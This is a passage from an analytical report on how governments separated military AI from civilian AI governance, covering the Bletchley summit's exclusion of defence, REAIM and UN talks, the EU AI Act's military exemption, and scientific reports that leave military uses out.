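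They also disagreed about where those talks should happen. Most states wanted a new process at the UN, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Several thought such a group would need a narrow task to make progress, such as working out how to design responsible systems or how governments could build confidence in one another's intentions.

Russia said it did not object to a dialogue as long as it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the forum, where every state has a seat and any one of them can block a decision. Just Security suspects the proposal was partly mischievous, because American opposition to an agenda item on emerging technologies had kept the Commission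 from meeting formally that year.

China supported a new UN process. It also accused the United States, which was absent, of weak oversight of its AI companies, the same developers that took part in the civilian AI summits. Just Security expects China to be cautious in practice about any limits that would deprive it of a military advantage.

The sponsors had to choose between asking the First Committee for a new process in October, before the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had decided the future of the weapons talks, and waiting a year. They brought a third resolution, which the UN adopted, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The announcement came in early November, so it presumably refers to the committee's vote rather than the Assembly's. Its keywords include "structured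 dialogue", which suggests that the sponsors asked for more organised talks than those in June, though not necessarily for the working group that many states wanted.

The CCW expert group had a more ambitious task, since it was preparing elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The treaty's members set the group's mandate in mid-November 2023, about two weeks after Bletchley, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The group had to work by consensus, and it held its last two sessions in March and August–September 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. Before the treaty's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules. On 21 November states instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, CNA's *Nations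 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Any one of the treaty's 128 parties can block a decision, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result.

### What the texts mean for a model bought from a company

The Political Declaration's ten measures apply when the army of an endorsing government buys a general-purpose model for planning or intelligence, because the definition of AI does not depend on who built the system and the measures cover use as well as development. The General Assembly's 2024 wording is about as broad, since a purchased model is an AI capability and a planning tool built on it is a system enabled by that capability. The A Coruña principles on testing and training presumably apply too, since an army can test a bought product and train its staff to use it. Only the weapons talks exclude such a model, unless it becomes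 part of a weapon.

The Political Declaration's measures apply to AI in general, and none was written specifically for frontier models. Legal review, senior oversight, testing, training and the ability to switch a system off are just as sensible for a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage as for a frontier model. A measure designed for frontier models might require an army to find out which dangerous abilities the developer had discovered in its own tests, or to get notice before the developer changed the model's safeguards.

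Some of the general duties are also hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The clearest case is Measure H, on explicit and well-defined uses, because developers build these models so that users can set the task themselves. An army can meet the measure if the "capability" is the tool it builds around the model. For example, it can define the tool's use as summarising patrol reports for intelligence staff and test it on old reports. If the "capability" is the model itself, the measure is hard to meet, because nobody designed the model for a defined military function.

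The states did not settle this, and the reading based on the tool is more workable. But it holds only as long as officers keep to the defined use. An officer with a summary on screen can ask the model to rank the buildings along the road as targets, and it may well produce a ranking, although nobody has tested it for that. Steene and Jenks warn that the less well defined a use is, the greater the chance of unintended functions or results. An army that takes H seriously would have to restrict what its staff can ask, or at least record what they ask.

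The audit duty in F is harder to meet when an army buys a general-purpose model than when it builds its own system, because the developer holds the records of how the model was made and may regard the training data and methods as trade secrets. The states promised to "ensure" that their personnel can audit this material, so a defence ministry would have to obtain access in the contract or buy from someone else. Testing the finished product would help with measure I, and some armies may decide it is enough, but F is about how a system was made, and tests of its answers do not reveal what went into its training.

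Measure I comes closest to addressing a problem typical of commercial models. The states asked for checks on systems that update continuously, which Steene and Jenks discuss as systems that learn while in use. A language model on a company's servers may not learn from its users, but the company can replace it with a new version, and the army's earlier tests may then no longer be valid. The words "continuously updating" are broad enough to include this, even if the drafters had something else in mind. An army that runs a fixed copy on its own network avoids the problem until it installs the next version.

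Measure C covers "high-consequence" applications, and the Declaration leaves each government to judge which applications qualify. If a commander uses an AI summary of reports to decide where to strike, an error in it may have consequences as grave as those of a fault in a weapon. Yet summarising reports does not sound like a high-consequence application, and senior officials might reasonably leave it to others.

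All ten measures in the Declaration are addressed to states, so the developer that sells the model has made no commitments under it. The frameworks that sixteen companies promised in Seoul do not require them to help a defence ministry meet the measures either. Whether an officer's language model meets them therefore depends largely on what the ministry asked for when it bought the model.

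## Why governments kept the two subjects apart

On 7 September 2023, almost eight weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, the British minister for defence procurement, James Cartlidge, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that the summit would not cover defence. One member had pressed him on whether AI in weaponry raised any issues of its own. Cartlidge agreed that it did, and said the prime minister was holding a summit on AI safety because of public anxiety about AI. He then added that "defence will not be included in that", according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

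So the campaigners who said Britain had ruled the subject out had better grounds for saying so than the summit's own papers suggest. Cartlidge gave no reason for the decision. Later in the session, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, asked whether the summit would take up autonomous weapons as "a significant strand". The minister's reply mentioned the UN weapons talks and NATO but not the summit.

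The reasons must be inferred mostly from indirect evidence. Ministers and officials described how Britain regulates its own weapons, or why it wanted certain countries at the summit, and some of what they said would justify keeping the subjects apart. Only the argument about existing forums was an official position on where governments should discuss military AI, and it was limited to weapons.

### Keeping China at the table

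The Labour MP Darren Jones predicted in August 2023 that military matters would be off the agenda if China came, and explained why in UKTN. He divided AI safety into economic risk and national security, and national security into military and civil parts. He saw little hope of global agreement on the military part. If China attended, he expected tension between Beijing and Washington and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy to make the subject too difficult. If China did not attend, he thought there would probably be some discussion, but that it would settle nothing.

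Jones was guessing what would happen, not reporting a Chinese demand, and one of the two obstacles he named was British. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, had worked with the Chinese government during the preparations, but he mentioned no such demand when he described China's part in the summit to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

A boycott by China also looks unlikely, because China had endorsed the call to action at The Hague earlier that year and did not object to discussing military AI as such.

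Still, the British had good reason to be careful. Clifford called bringing China to the table "a huge step forward" and pointed out that the countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration accounted for most of the world's population and economic output. A government that valued China's attendance that much may well have dropped military AI before anyone objected. This is probably the most believable version of the China argument, but it is an inference about British caution and gives little evidence of what China wanted.

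On 1 November 2023, while delegates were meeting at Bletchley, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London about the new American AI safety institute, which was to give regulators technical guidance on subjects such as watermarking and algorithmic discrimination. The same day, she announced the endorsements of the Political Declaration on military AI, which China had not joined. China still signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Clifford said it participated fully in the next day's talks between ministers.

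China evidently did not leave the summit over an American announcement about military AI made about an hour away by road. It is impossible to know whether China would have stayed if Harris had announced the declaration inside the summit and asked the other delegations to sign it. The episode does show that the American government was comfortable presenting its civilian and military policies on the same day. British MPs were slower to connect the two. A week later, the chair of the Commons committee questioned Clifford's colleague Emran Mian closely about Harris's plans for the institute, but not about the military declaration.

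### Forums that already existed

The British government said autonomous weapons belonged with the CCW expert group. Cartlidge told the Lords that Britain had found the weapons talks an effective forum, because governments have to build consensus when they make international law. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, which the Ministry of Defence published in February 2024, called the group "the most appropriate international forum" for negotiations. If diplomats with the right mandate are already meeting in Geneva, raising the same subject at a technology summit may only give reluctant states a second place to object.

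Lord Browne thought the talks were stalled. He told Cartlidge that the only decision states had ever made there was to return to the subject at the next meeting. He said Russia in particular had used the consensus rule as an effective veto. More than 90 countries had by then declared support for a legally binding instrument.

His committee took the same position in its December 2023 report, after ten months' work and oral evidence from 35 witnesses. According to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), the committee found the government's wish to confine the subject to the expert group "surprising", since a year of discussion there had produced "no substantive results". It wanted states to agree quickly on an instrument prohibiting any weapon that could not comply with humanitarian law. The committee thought Britain should lead the effort, given the country's ambition to promote safe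 AI around the world, according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023).

The ministry answered that Britain had been active in the group. In March 2023 it had co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons, and in May it had joined 51 other states in a statement on human responsibility. In November it had helped to agree the group's new mandate.

But the ministry did not want the quick agreement that the committee had asked for. It argued that humanitarian law already prohibited the outcomes the committee feared. It also declined to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, because others might use one as the starting point for a ban, a prospect it described as a threat to British defence interests. The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, told the Lords in April 2024 that a swift new instrument "would be a gift to our adversaries" (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

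These positions are more compatible than they first appear. A government that believes new rules would restrain its own forces but not Russia's has little to fear from a forum in which any state can block them. Jones claimed that Britain had blocked the weapons talks at some stages. The ministry's list of initiatives suggests that the government wanted the talks to produce something, though probably a restatement of existing law rather than a ban. Either way, Britain preferred the expert group partly because of the result it wanted, and not only to avoid duplication.

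Bletchley would not necessarily have done better. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, who served on the committee, told the House he was sure nothing would come of attempts to tighten humanitarian law. If he was right, talks at a summit would have deadlocked too. The group has since agreed on a final report, which is more than its critics expected, but states still have no accord.

The argument's larger weakness is that the expert group deals only with weapons. The UK government in effect acknowledged this later, when it told the UN that it welcomed the chance to consider military AI beyond autonomous weapons. In November 2023 the forums for that wider subject were REAIM, which had met once, and the group of states around the Political Declaration. Neither had tried to work out what armies should do about frontier models.

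### Different law and different experts

Different laws also apply to military and civilian AI, and different people have expertise in each. Nobody in the British government seems to have given this as a reason for the summit's agenda, but it is a fairly natural inference from how officials described their work.

Paul Lincoln, then the Ministry of Defence's second most senior official, told the Lords committee that the ministry's approach to AI was not novel, even though the technology was. A new weapon must pass safety reviews and trials. It also goes through an Article 36 review, named after an article in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, in which lawyers decide whether international law would prohibit its use. They apply principles such as distinction, which requires forces to tell military targets from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm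 to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Staff at an AI safety institute might spend a week trying to get a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and then write down how far they got. This takes different skills from a military lawyer's review of a new weapon under Article 36, and someone good at one may know nothing about the other. In a submission to the UN on autonomous weapons, the UK government cited Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute as evidence of its leadership on AI, and in the next sentence said that its defence uses came under a separate set of ethical principles.

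However, the lawyers need the testers' results. Lord Browne asked Lincoln whether a "black box", a system whose workings even its builder does not understand, could pass an Article 36 review. Lincoln replied that people had to understand how a system operates, and that it had to be demonstrably reliable. In 2023 nobody fully understood how large language models operate, and testing their reliability was much of the new institute's purpose. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, who gave evidence beside Lincoln, said the ministry was looking at how to review systems that keep learning in the field, but was "probably not there yet".

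Copinger-Symes also gave an example of how a civilian model could help to make a military one. A program that recognises enemy tanks may have been trained mostly on pictures of them in dark green European countryside, and then miss one in a desert. He had not tried it, but he was fairly confident that generative AI could turn one picture of a tank into many, with different landscapes and camouflage, to train the program. Browne objected that the generative model might pass on its own biases, and Copinger-Symes accepted that nobody could eliminate bias completely. An army that used this method would have a practical reason to care about the civilian model's quality well before any legal question of distinction arose.

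The Ministry of Defence treated the civilian principles as relevant to its work. When the Lords committee encouraged the government to apply the Bletchley Declaration to defence, the ministry answered that the Declaration was already "well aligned" with its approach. It promised to look at ways of applying the principles more explicitly, and to keep working with the AI Safety Institute on threats from frontier models. The answer is weak evidence, because it is easy to be aligned with a text as general as the Declaration. But officials who believed that defence needed wholly different principles would presumably have said so in their reply.

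Lincoln told the committee that the ministry might pay AI specialists half of what they could earn in the private sector, or less. The AI Safety Institute was hiring from companies and universities at the same time, and Mian told MPs he was pleasantly surprised by the calibre of the people it attracted. When experts are scarce, there is a reasonable case for sharing what they learn. Differences of law and training support having separate working groups, as governments do for most complicated subjects, but are a weaker reason for separate summits.

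### Defence secrecy and open science

Another argument is that armed forces cannot discuss their systems as openly as scientists and companies discuss theirs. This too is an inference, but the ministry's reply to the Lords supports it. The ministry said that defence and security work limits how far it can engage with outsiders, that it does not usually consult the general public, and that information on classified programmes would reach Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms".

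Military AI would have fitted badly into the scientific report that ministers commissioned at Bletchley, because no defence ministry would describe the weaknesses of its targeting software to a panel on which China had a seat. Each of the 28 countries could nominate an expert, and the British wanted people from outside government without large commercial interests. Clifford thought this mattered because every country could then take part on equal terms.

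However, companies and governments were clearly able to share sensitive information when they wanted to. The British had already found ways to handle it, such as their smaller session on model testing. Clifford told MPs that the institute had negotiated access under which the companies would not use its test questions in later versions of their models. Otherwise, officials who asked a model about biological weapons might give later versions sensitive information. The access agreements were complicated because they had to protect trade secrets as well as security.

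Defence officials can also say a good deal in public. Copinger-Symes told the Lords, in a session broadcast online, that British forces had used commercially available AI tools during the 2023 evacuation from Sudan to find safe places and gatherings of civilians. He said their systems for recognising targets were mostly still in research and development. The ministry later published the minutes of six meetings of its AI ethics panel. REAIM also depends on military officers being able to discuss AI with companies and academics.

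The Lords committee said there were established ways of handling sensitive information and that ministers must not use secrecy to avoid accountability. The same reasoning applies to the summits. Secrecy is a good reason to keep particular systems off an international agenda, but it does not stop governments from discussing how an army should test a model it has bought.

### A subject small enough to agree on

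Clifford came closest to explaining the British agenda when he described how hard it had been to reach agreement even without military AI. Before the preparations began, governments had no shared statement of what frontier AI was, and he said the definition had been contentious. The organisers were also in a hurry because they expected much more powerful models in 2024. Clifford had joined the technology department only about ten weeks before he gave evidence. He admitted that in the summer the team would probably have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda.

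Even the narrow subject left large disagreements, of which Clifford named three. Governments differed on whether developers should publish their models in full, so that anyone could use and alter them, and on whether bias and economic inequality counted as safety issues. Many also wanted to know where poorer countries would fit in if a few companies in the United States, Britain and China controlled the technology. A host already facing these disagreements would understandably not want to add the conduct of war.

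The government also chose objectives that required little of anyone. Those it later reported on, in a statement published by UK Parliament, included identifying areas for joint safety research and measures that individual organisations should take. A country could support both without changing much, including how it ran its army.

But the summit included other subjects on which governments disagreed. The roundtables covered bias, although governments could not agree whether it was a safety question, and the publication of models came up both there and in the negotiations over the declaration. The British wrote about these subjects in general terms. Clifford said they "obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". The British could have tried the same with military AI, perhaps with one roundtable and a sentence affirming that states should test military systems carefully.

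Baroness Hodgson, another member of the Lords committee, wanted something similar. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records her congratulating the government on Bletchley and hoping that weapon systems would be "part of the conversation at future summits". This was a modest request, because talking about weapon systems would not have required a treaty, and the organisers of Bletchley had been prepared to count a conversation about civilian AI as a success.

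### Who signed which texts

If leaving out military AI kept China in the summits and made agreement easier, there should be some sign of it in which governments signed the later texts. In the table, "yes" means a government endorsed the text. The Bletchley and Paris texts belong to the summit track and the other four to the military track.

| Country | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 | REAIM The Hague, 2023 | Political Declaration, 2023 | REAIM Seoul, 2024 | REAIM A Coruña, 2026 |
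|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | Not invited | No | Not invited | Not invited |

China fits Jones's prediction fairly well from late 2023 onwards. It endorsed both civilian texts and none of the three military texts that followed The Hague. This gives some support to the idea that a cautious host would avoid military AI. But China has also voted for a UN resolution on military AI, so it may be objecting to forums run by the United States and its allies. However, it did attend Bletchley, which was also such a forum.

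American endorsement depended more on timing than on whether a text was civilian or military. The United States endorsed every text in the table up to the end of 2024. After the change of government in January 2025, it refused to endorse both the civilian Paris statement and the military A Coruña principles. Two weeks after A Coruña, it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China. Separating the two subjects did not stop the United States or Britain from refusing to endorse the civilian text in Paris.

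India is the clearest case of a country that joins one track and not the other. It has endorsed the civilian texts and hosted a summit, but has endorsed none of the four military texts. A combined text might have lost India's signature, though this is uncertain because a single vague sentence on military use would have committed India to much less than a whole declaration. Russia endorsed none of these texts, so its record doesn't show whether combining the subjects would have lost signatures.

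The endorsement totals don't support the claim that a narrow agenda makes agreement easier. About 60 states endorsed the military text at The Hague, nine months before 28 countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Bletchley was a smaller meeting, so the totals are not fully comparable, but the Hague endorsements show that military AI was not too divisive for a joint text in 2023. New Delhi had a far broader agenda than Bletchley and drew many more endorsements, while A Coruña kept to one subject and lost support.

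Whether governments sign a text seems to depend more on what it requires of them than on how many subjects it covers. The British probably secured agreement at Bletchley as much through general wording as through narrow scope. If so, leaving out military AI simplified the negotiations and may have been sensible with so little time, but it was not the only way to get 28 signatures.

### Seoul, with both meetings in one year

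South Korea hosted both an AI summit and a REAIM summit in 2024, and the United Kingdom helped to host both. The two governments still kept the subjects apart, so the split that year was not due to the meetings having different hosts.

South Korea's reasons have to be inferred from how it came to host the two summits. It had committed to a separate military series by helping to organise the first REAIM summit before the British announced their own summit. It then agreed to host an AI summit that the British had pitched as one about safety, so each event had its own established subject.

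Worry about Chinese sensitivities explains little in South Korea's case, since the country invited China to a summit devoted to military AI a few months later. When China declined to endorse the result, South Korea went ahead without it. Secrecy does not explain much either, since REAIM was designed to include companies and researchers.

The argument that other forums already existed is much more convincing, and it applies more strongly to South Korea than to Britain. For Britain in 2023, the other forum was mainly a slow set of UN talks about weapons. South Korea was about to host a forum on military AI in general, so it could leave the subject out of the May summit and still have it discussed. This also answers part of the Lords' criticism of Britain, because by September 2024 governments could discuss the intelligence officer's language model somewhere other than the expert group, even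 if they chose to talk mostly about other things.

Each subject had a good forum, but that does not explain why the two forums were not linked. South Korea could have asked the May summit to send its findings on frontier models to the September one, or asked both summits the same question about model testing. France came slightly closer to linking the subjects a few months later with the defence talks at its own AI summit.

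South Korea has since had another reason to keep the military series separate. Much of its diplomacy on military AI centers on the UN resolutions it sponsors, and it has spent years getting the subject its own place at the UN. The AI summits change host, name and priorities each time, so South Korea would be taking a risk if it handed military AI to the next host.

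## Military exclusions in treaties, laws and scientific reports

In 2025, South Korea and the Netherlands persuaded most UN members to hold talks on military AI, while diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led separate negotiations on civilian AI. The civilian negotiations produced resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August. It created an international scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the preamble, states noted that the resolution and the activities of both bodies are "limited to the non-military domain".

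The hosts of the AI summits left out military AI mainly by choosing other subjects, so a later host could add it without breaking any rule. The UN panel has less freedom because its mandate excludes military AI. The Council of Europe and the European Union have written comparable exclusions into binding law, and some researchers have excluded military AI from their own studies.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

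Negotiators tightened the UN limit in stages. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only in its description of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states decided to set up the two bodies. A panel member could have argued that this wording described the Compact and did not restrict the panel.

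The United Nations draft of 24 June stated that the resolution itself "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes, which left some doubt about the panel's later work. The draft of 17 July removed that doubt by naming the activities of the panel and the Dialogue in the exclusion, and the Assembly kept that wording almost unchanged.

Their reasons for tightening it can only be inferred. The secretary-general had published his report on military AI on 5 June, so governments could expect separate talks on the subject. The limit may also have made the resolution easier to adopt without a vote, since a government that opposed any UN role in military AI had less reason to object to a panel that would not study military AI.

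The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members early in 2026 on the secretary-general's recommendation. Bruun and colleagues report that the panel's task is to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, without prescribing policy. The panel could presumably report that language models tend to drop important details from long summaries, and a defence ministry could draw its own conclusions from that finding. But the panel could not study how often intelligence officers act on such summaries.

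The limit will be harder to apply to uses that are not clearly military or civilian. If a state's intelligence agency uses a commercial model to break into another country's power grid, some governments would call it a military use and others would not. The sentence in the preamble contains no test for telling the two apart. The Dialogue has a similar problem. Its subjects include human oversight of AI in compliance with international law, and diplomats in the weapons talks have spent years on almost the same question.

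According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the General Assembly adopted several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI before it took up military AI in late 2024. The UN did not always keep the two subjects separate. The secretary-general listed both the Pact for the Future (resolution 79/1) and the Global Digital Compact annexed to it among the UN processes relevant to military AI, although the negotiators of resolution 79/325 described the Compact as dealing with the non-military domain.

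Spain helped to negotiate this civilian-only panel while it was preparing to host the REAIM summit.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The convention does not apply to matters of national defence (Council of Europe, 2024). This exclusion covers any use of an army's language model that counts as a defence matter, whether the model is choosing targets or sorting job applications.

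The convention has a separate exemption for national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) places it in Article 3(2) and describes it as the first of three exemptions. It covers activities that protect national security interests, whoever carries them out. A third exemption covers research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

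The national security exemption comes with a reminder that states must still respect their international obligations. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights contains no general exclusion for national security. European governments remain liable under that Convention if they use AI in ways that violate human rights.

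The same reasoning applies at least partly to armed forces. Although the AI convention leaves out defence, states still have duties under other treaties, including those on humanitarian law. But the exclusion exempts defence ministries from the convention's own monitoring, which includes an independent oversight mechanism in each country and a conference of the parties that follows up on what governments do.

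The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. A company that wants to sell the same model to the public and an army will learn more from the EU's AI Act, which regulates the market.

### The exclusion in the EU AI Act

Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they are marketed, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies to both ministries and private contractors. The paragraph also excludes systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. A European army could therefore buy analysis from a system that runs abroad without bringing the system under the Act.

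The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the sentence on military systems. It reads the same in the amended *Article 2 Scope* as in Vogiatzoglou's 2024 quotation.

EU legislators explained the exclusion of national security and defence in recital 24 of the original AI Act, published by the Council of the EU. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. The legislators excluded national security because the EU treaties make it the sole responsibility of member states. For defence, they added that public international law already governs the field and is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities.

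This second reason is convincing for weapons but less so for an army's office software. Humanitarian law governs what a commander may attack after reading a summary of patrol reports, but it gives the developer little guidance on how to test the model that wrote the summary. The military AI texts that cover testing, such as the Political Declaration, are not binding.

The European Commission wants authorities to read the exclusions narrowly to avoid defeating the Act's purpose, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The word "exclusively" is therefore important, especially for companies with more than one kind of customer.

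### One company with a civilian and a military customer

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model to the public in the EU as a chatbot and also supplies a version to a defence ministry, whose intelligence officers use it to summarise patrol reports. The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that people build on them.

The Act's duties apply because the model is sold to the public, and they still apply if a ministry also buys it. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

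Under the code, those providers must by default consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The company would therefore have to examine some abilities of obvious military interest, but in a model on the open market. The ministry's version may have different safeguards and data.

Even these duties may not apply to some dangerous models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that the current rules do not seem to let regulators classify ESM3, a protein model, as having systemic risk, although such models could make biological weapons easier to develop. A large language model like the one in this example fits the definition much better.

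Under the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface, according to *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), which cites recital 97. A public chatbot is therefore a system as well as a way to sell the model. The duties on a system depend largely on its use. The Act bans some practices, puts heavy requirements on high-risk systems and requires transparency from certain others.

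The ministry's tool for summarising patrol reports is also a system, but none of the Act's duties on systems apply to it as long as the ministry uses it only for defence.

Uses change, though, and the legislators dealt with several such cases in recital 24. The table applies their explanation to the example.

| What happens | Does the Act apply to the system? | Who should ensure compliance |
|---|---|---|
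| The company sells the chatbot to the public | Yes | The company, and in some cases the organisation using it |
| An officer uses the public chatbot to summarise patrol reports | Not to that use | Nobody for that use; the company's duties to its other customers continue |
| The ministry uses its own tool only for defence | No | Nobody |
| A civilian agency borrows the ministry's tool for flood relief | Yes, for the civilian use | The agency, unless the tool already complies |
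| The company sells one tool to both the army and the police | Yes | The company; the army may still use the tool for defence |

The flood agency has the hardest task. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify points out that using a military system "even briefly" for civilian purposes brings it under the Act. The agency would then be responsible for a tool it did not build or buy. The ministry might also refuse to hand over the records the agency needed to show compliance, since military systems may be trained on classified material. In an emergency, the agency would probably either use the tool first and deal with the Act later or decide not to borrow it.

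Moving a system from civilian to military use is much easier than the reverse. The Act does not cover the military use of a civilian system, "with or without modification", so its rules on systems would not stop the company from removing some of the chatbot's safeguards at the ministry's request. Removing them may be reasonable, since a bomb disposal unit would have little use for a model that refuses every question about explosives. But the Act does not require anyone to check that the company removed only the safeguards that interfered with the ministry's work.

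Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, a company can sell one compliant system to both civilian and military buyers, and the army remains free to use it for defence. Vogiatzoglou thinks such a supplier will have to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. But the company would have reason to build a second system only if the defence ministry wanted something the compliant version could not offer, or if a separate version were cheaper.

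### Questions the EU has not settled

The largest doubt in the example is whether the Act covers the model inside the ministry's tool. Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" and does not mention models. The same article's exclusions for scientific research and development, and for any research, testing or development before a product reaches the market, cover "AI systems or AI models". Taken literally, the contrast suggests that legislators excluded military systems but left the models inside them subject to the Act.

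This matters little if the ministry uses exactly the same model as the public, because the company already has duties for that model. It matters more if the company trains a special version on military documents and supplies it only to the ministry. A regulator could argue that this version is a general-purpose model that the company has placed on the market, and that Article 2(3) does not exempt it. The company could reply that it never offered this version on the market in any ordinary sense, and that the reasons in recital 24 apply to a military model as much as to a military system.

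The regulator's position is closer to the text of the Act, although the company's seems closer to what the legislators intended. Article 2(3) says generally that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. This gives the company another argument, but a weaker one if the ministry's work is ordinary defence administration. The paper on research exemptions finds the line between a model and a system legally uncertain, because the Act defines a system very broadly.

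Another dispute is whether the AI Act can exempt private companies that work on national security. In a 2020 case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception in EU law covers only purely governmental activity. The AI Act exempts national security systems regardless of who runs them, which Vogiatzoglou says arguably contradicts the court. A court that agreed with her could bring some private suppliers back under the Act. The ruling was about national security, so its effect on a company that serves only an army is less clear.

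The Act excludes national security but covers public security, and the boundary between them is also difficult to draw. The court distinguishes them mainly by how serious and specific the threat is. Terrorism can fall under either. When a company sells a system, it cannot know how serious a later threat will be or which agency will deal with it.

If the ministry's tool processes personal data that private companies collected, such as phone records, EU data protection rules may still apply even though the AI Act does not.

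Recital 24 of the EU AI Act covers systems sold for both military and non-military purposes, so the expert Lingevičius goes too far when he says in Tech Policy Press that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. His point about European companies that make military AI and also supply the police is stronger, since these companies are the most likely to need a court ruling.

EU industrial policy now promotes military and civilian AI under one plan, although the EU's main AI law still covers only civilian uses. In October 2025 the Commission named defence as one of 11 priority sectors in its Apply AI Strategy, which is meant to increase the use of AI. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's traditional separation of military and civilian AI.

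### What the scientific reports leave out

Ministers at Bletchley commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and modelled on the reports of the UN's climate panel. Its 2026 edition is relevant to military use mainly because it covers what models can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites it, along with another report, as a source on help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

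An army might want some of these abilities and fear others, but measuring them is different from studying how armies use models. Scientists can measure how much a model helps with a cyber-attack without asking whether the attacker is a criminal or a soldier, and the result is relevant to both. They would need other evidence to find out whether officers check a model's work before acting on it.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) describes military applications of frontier AI as "an important part" of safety governance but explicitly excludes them, "in keeping with" its research focus. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, co-led the report.

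This reason is nearly circular, because it amounts to saying that the subject is outside the report's scope. There may have been better reasons for the exclusion. The report relied on public information, which is scarce on military systems. Its contributors also included experts from Huawei, Tencent and several European organisations, who would probably not have agreed on an account of how the Chinese or European armed forces use AI.

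The assessment used 22 indicators to measure how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Because of the military exclusion, the results do not show whether the countries' armed forces report AI failures. Armed forces may do better than civilian bodies, since they are used to investigating accidents, or they may report nothing to anyone outside.

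Schwab and colleagues give much fuller reasons for their military exclusion. In August 2026 they published a study of rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, India, Israel and South Korea, but not the United States or China. They excluded every defence and national security instrument, however important general-purpose AI was to it.

One study excludes military AI for two reasons. The first is that military AI falls under separate legal regimes. The EU's exclusion is the clearest example, but the study found comparable exclusions across its sample. The second reason is that many defence rules are unpublished, so a researcher who finds nothing cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

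Classified military rules would have been a particular problem for the researchers' method. They recorded the confirmed absence of a rule as a finding in its own right, but only after they had searched all the relevant official sources and an outside expert had reviewed the results and found nothing more. Nobody could complete such a search for a defence ministry's classified instructions. If the researchers had counted every failure to find a rule as an absence, they might have reported that a country had no rules for military models when its rules were secret.

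They had a category for doubtful cases, "coverage uncertain", but it was meant to be temporary, until someone investigated further, and defence cases would often have stayed in it permanently. They could still have listed the published defence rules separately, without drawing totals from them. That would have meant a good deal of extra work for a partial list, which readers might have taken for a complete one.

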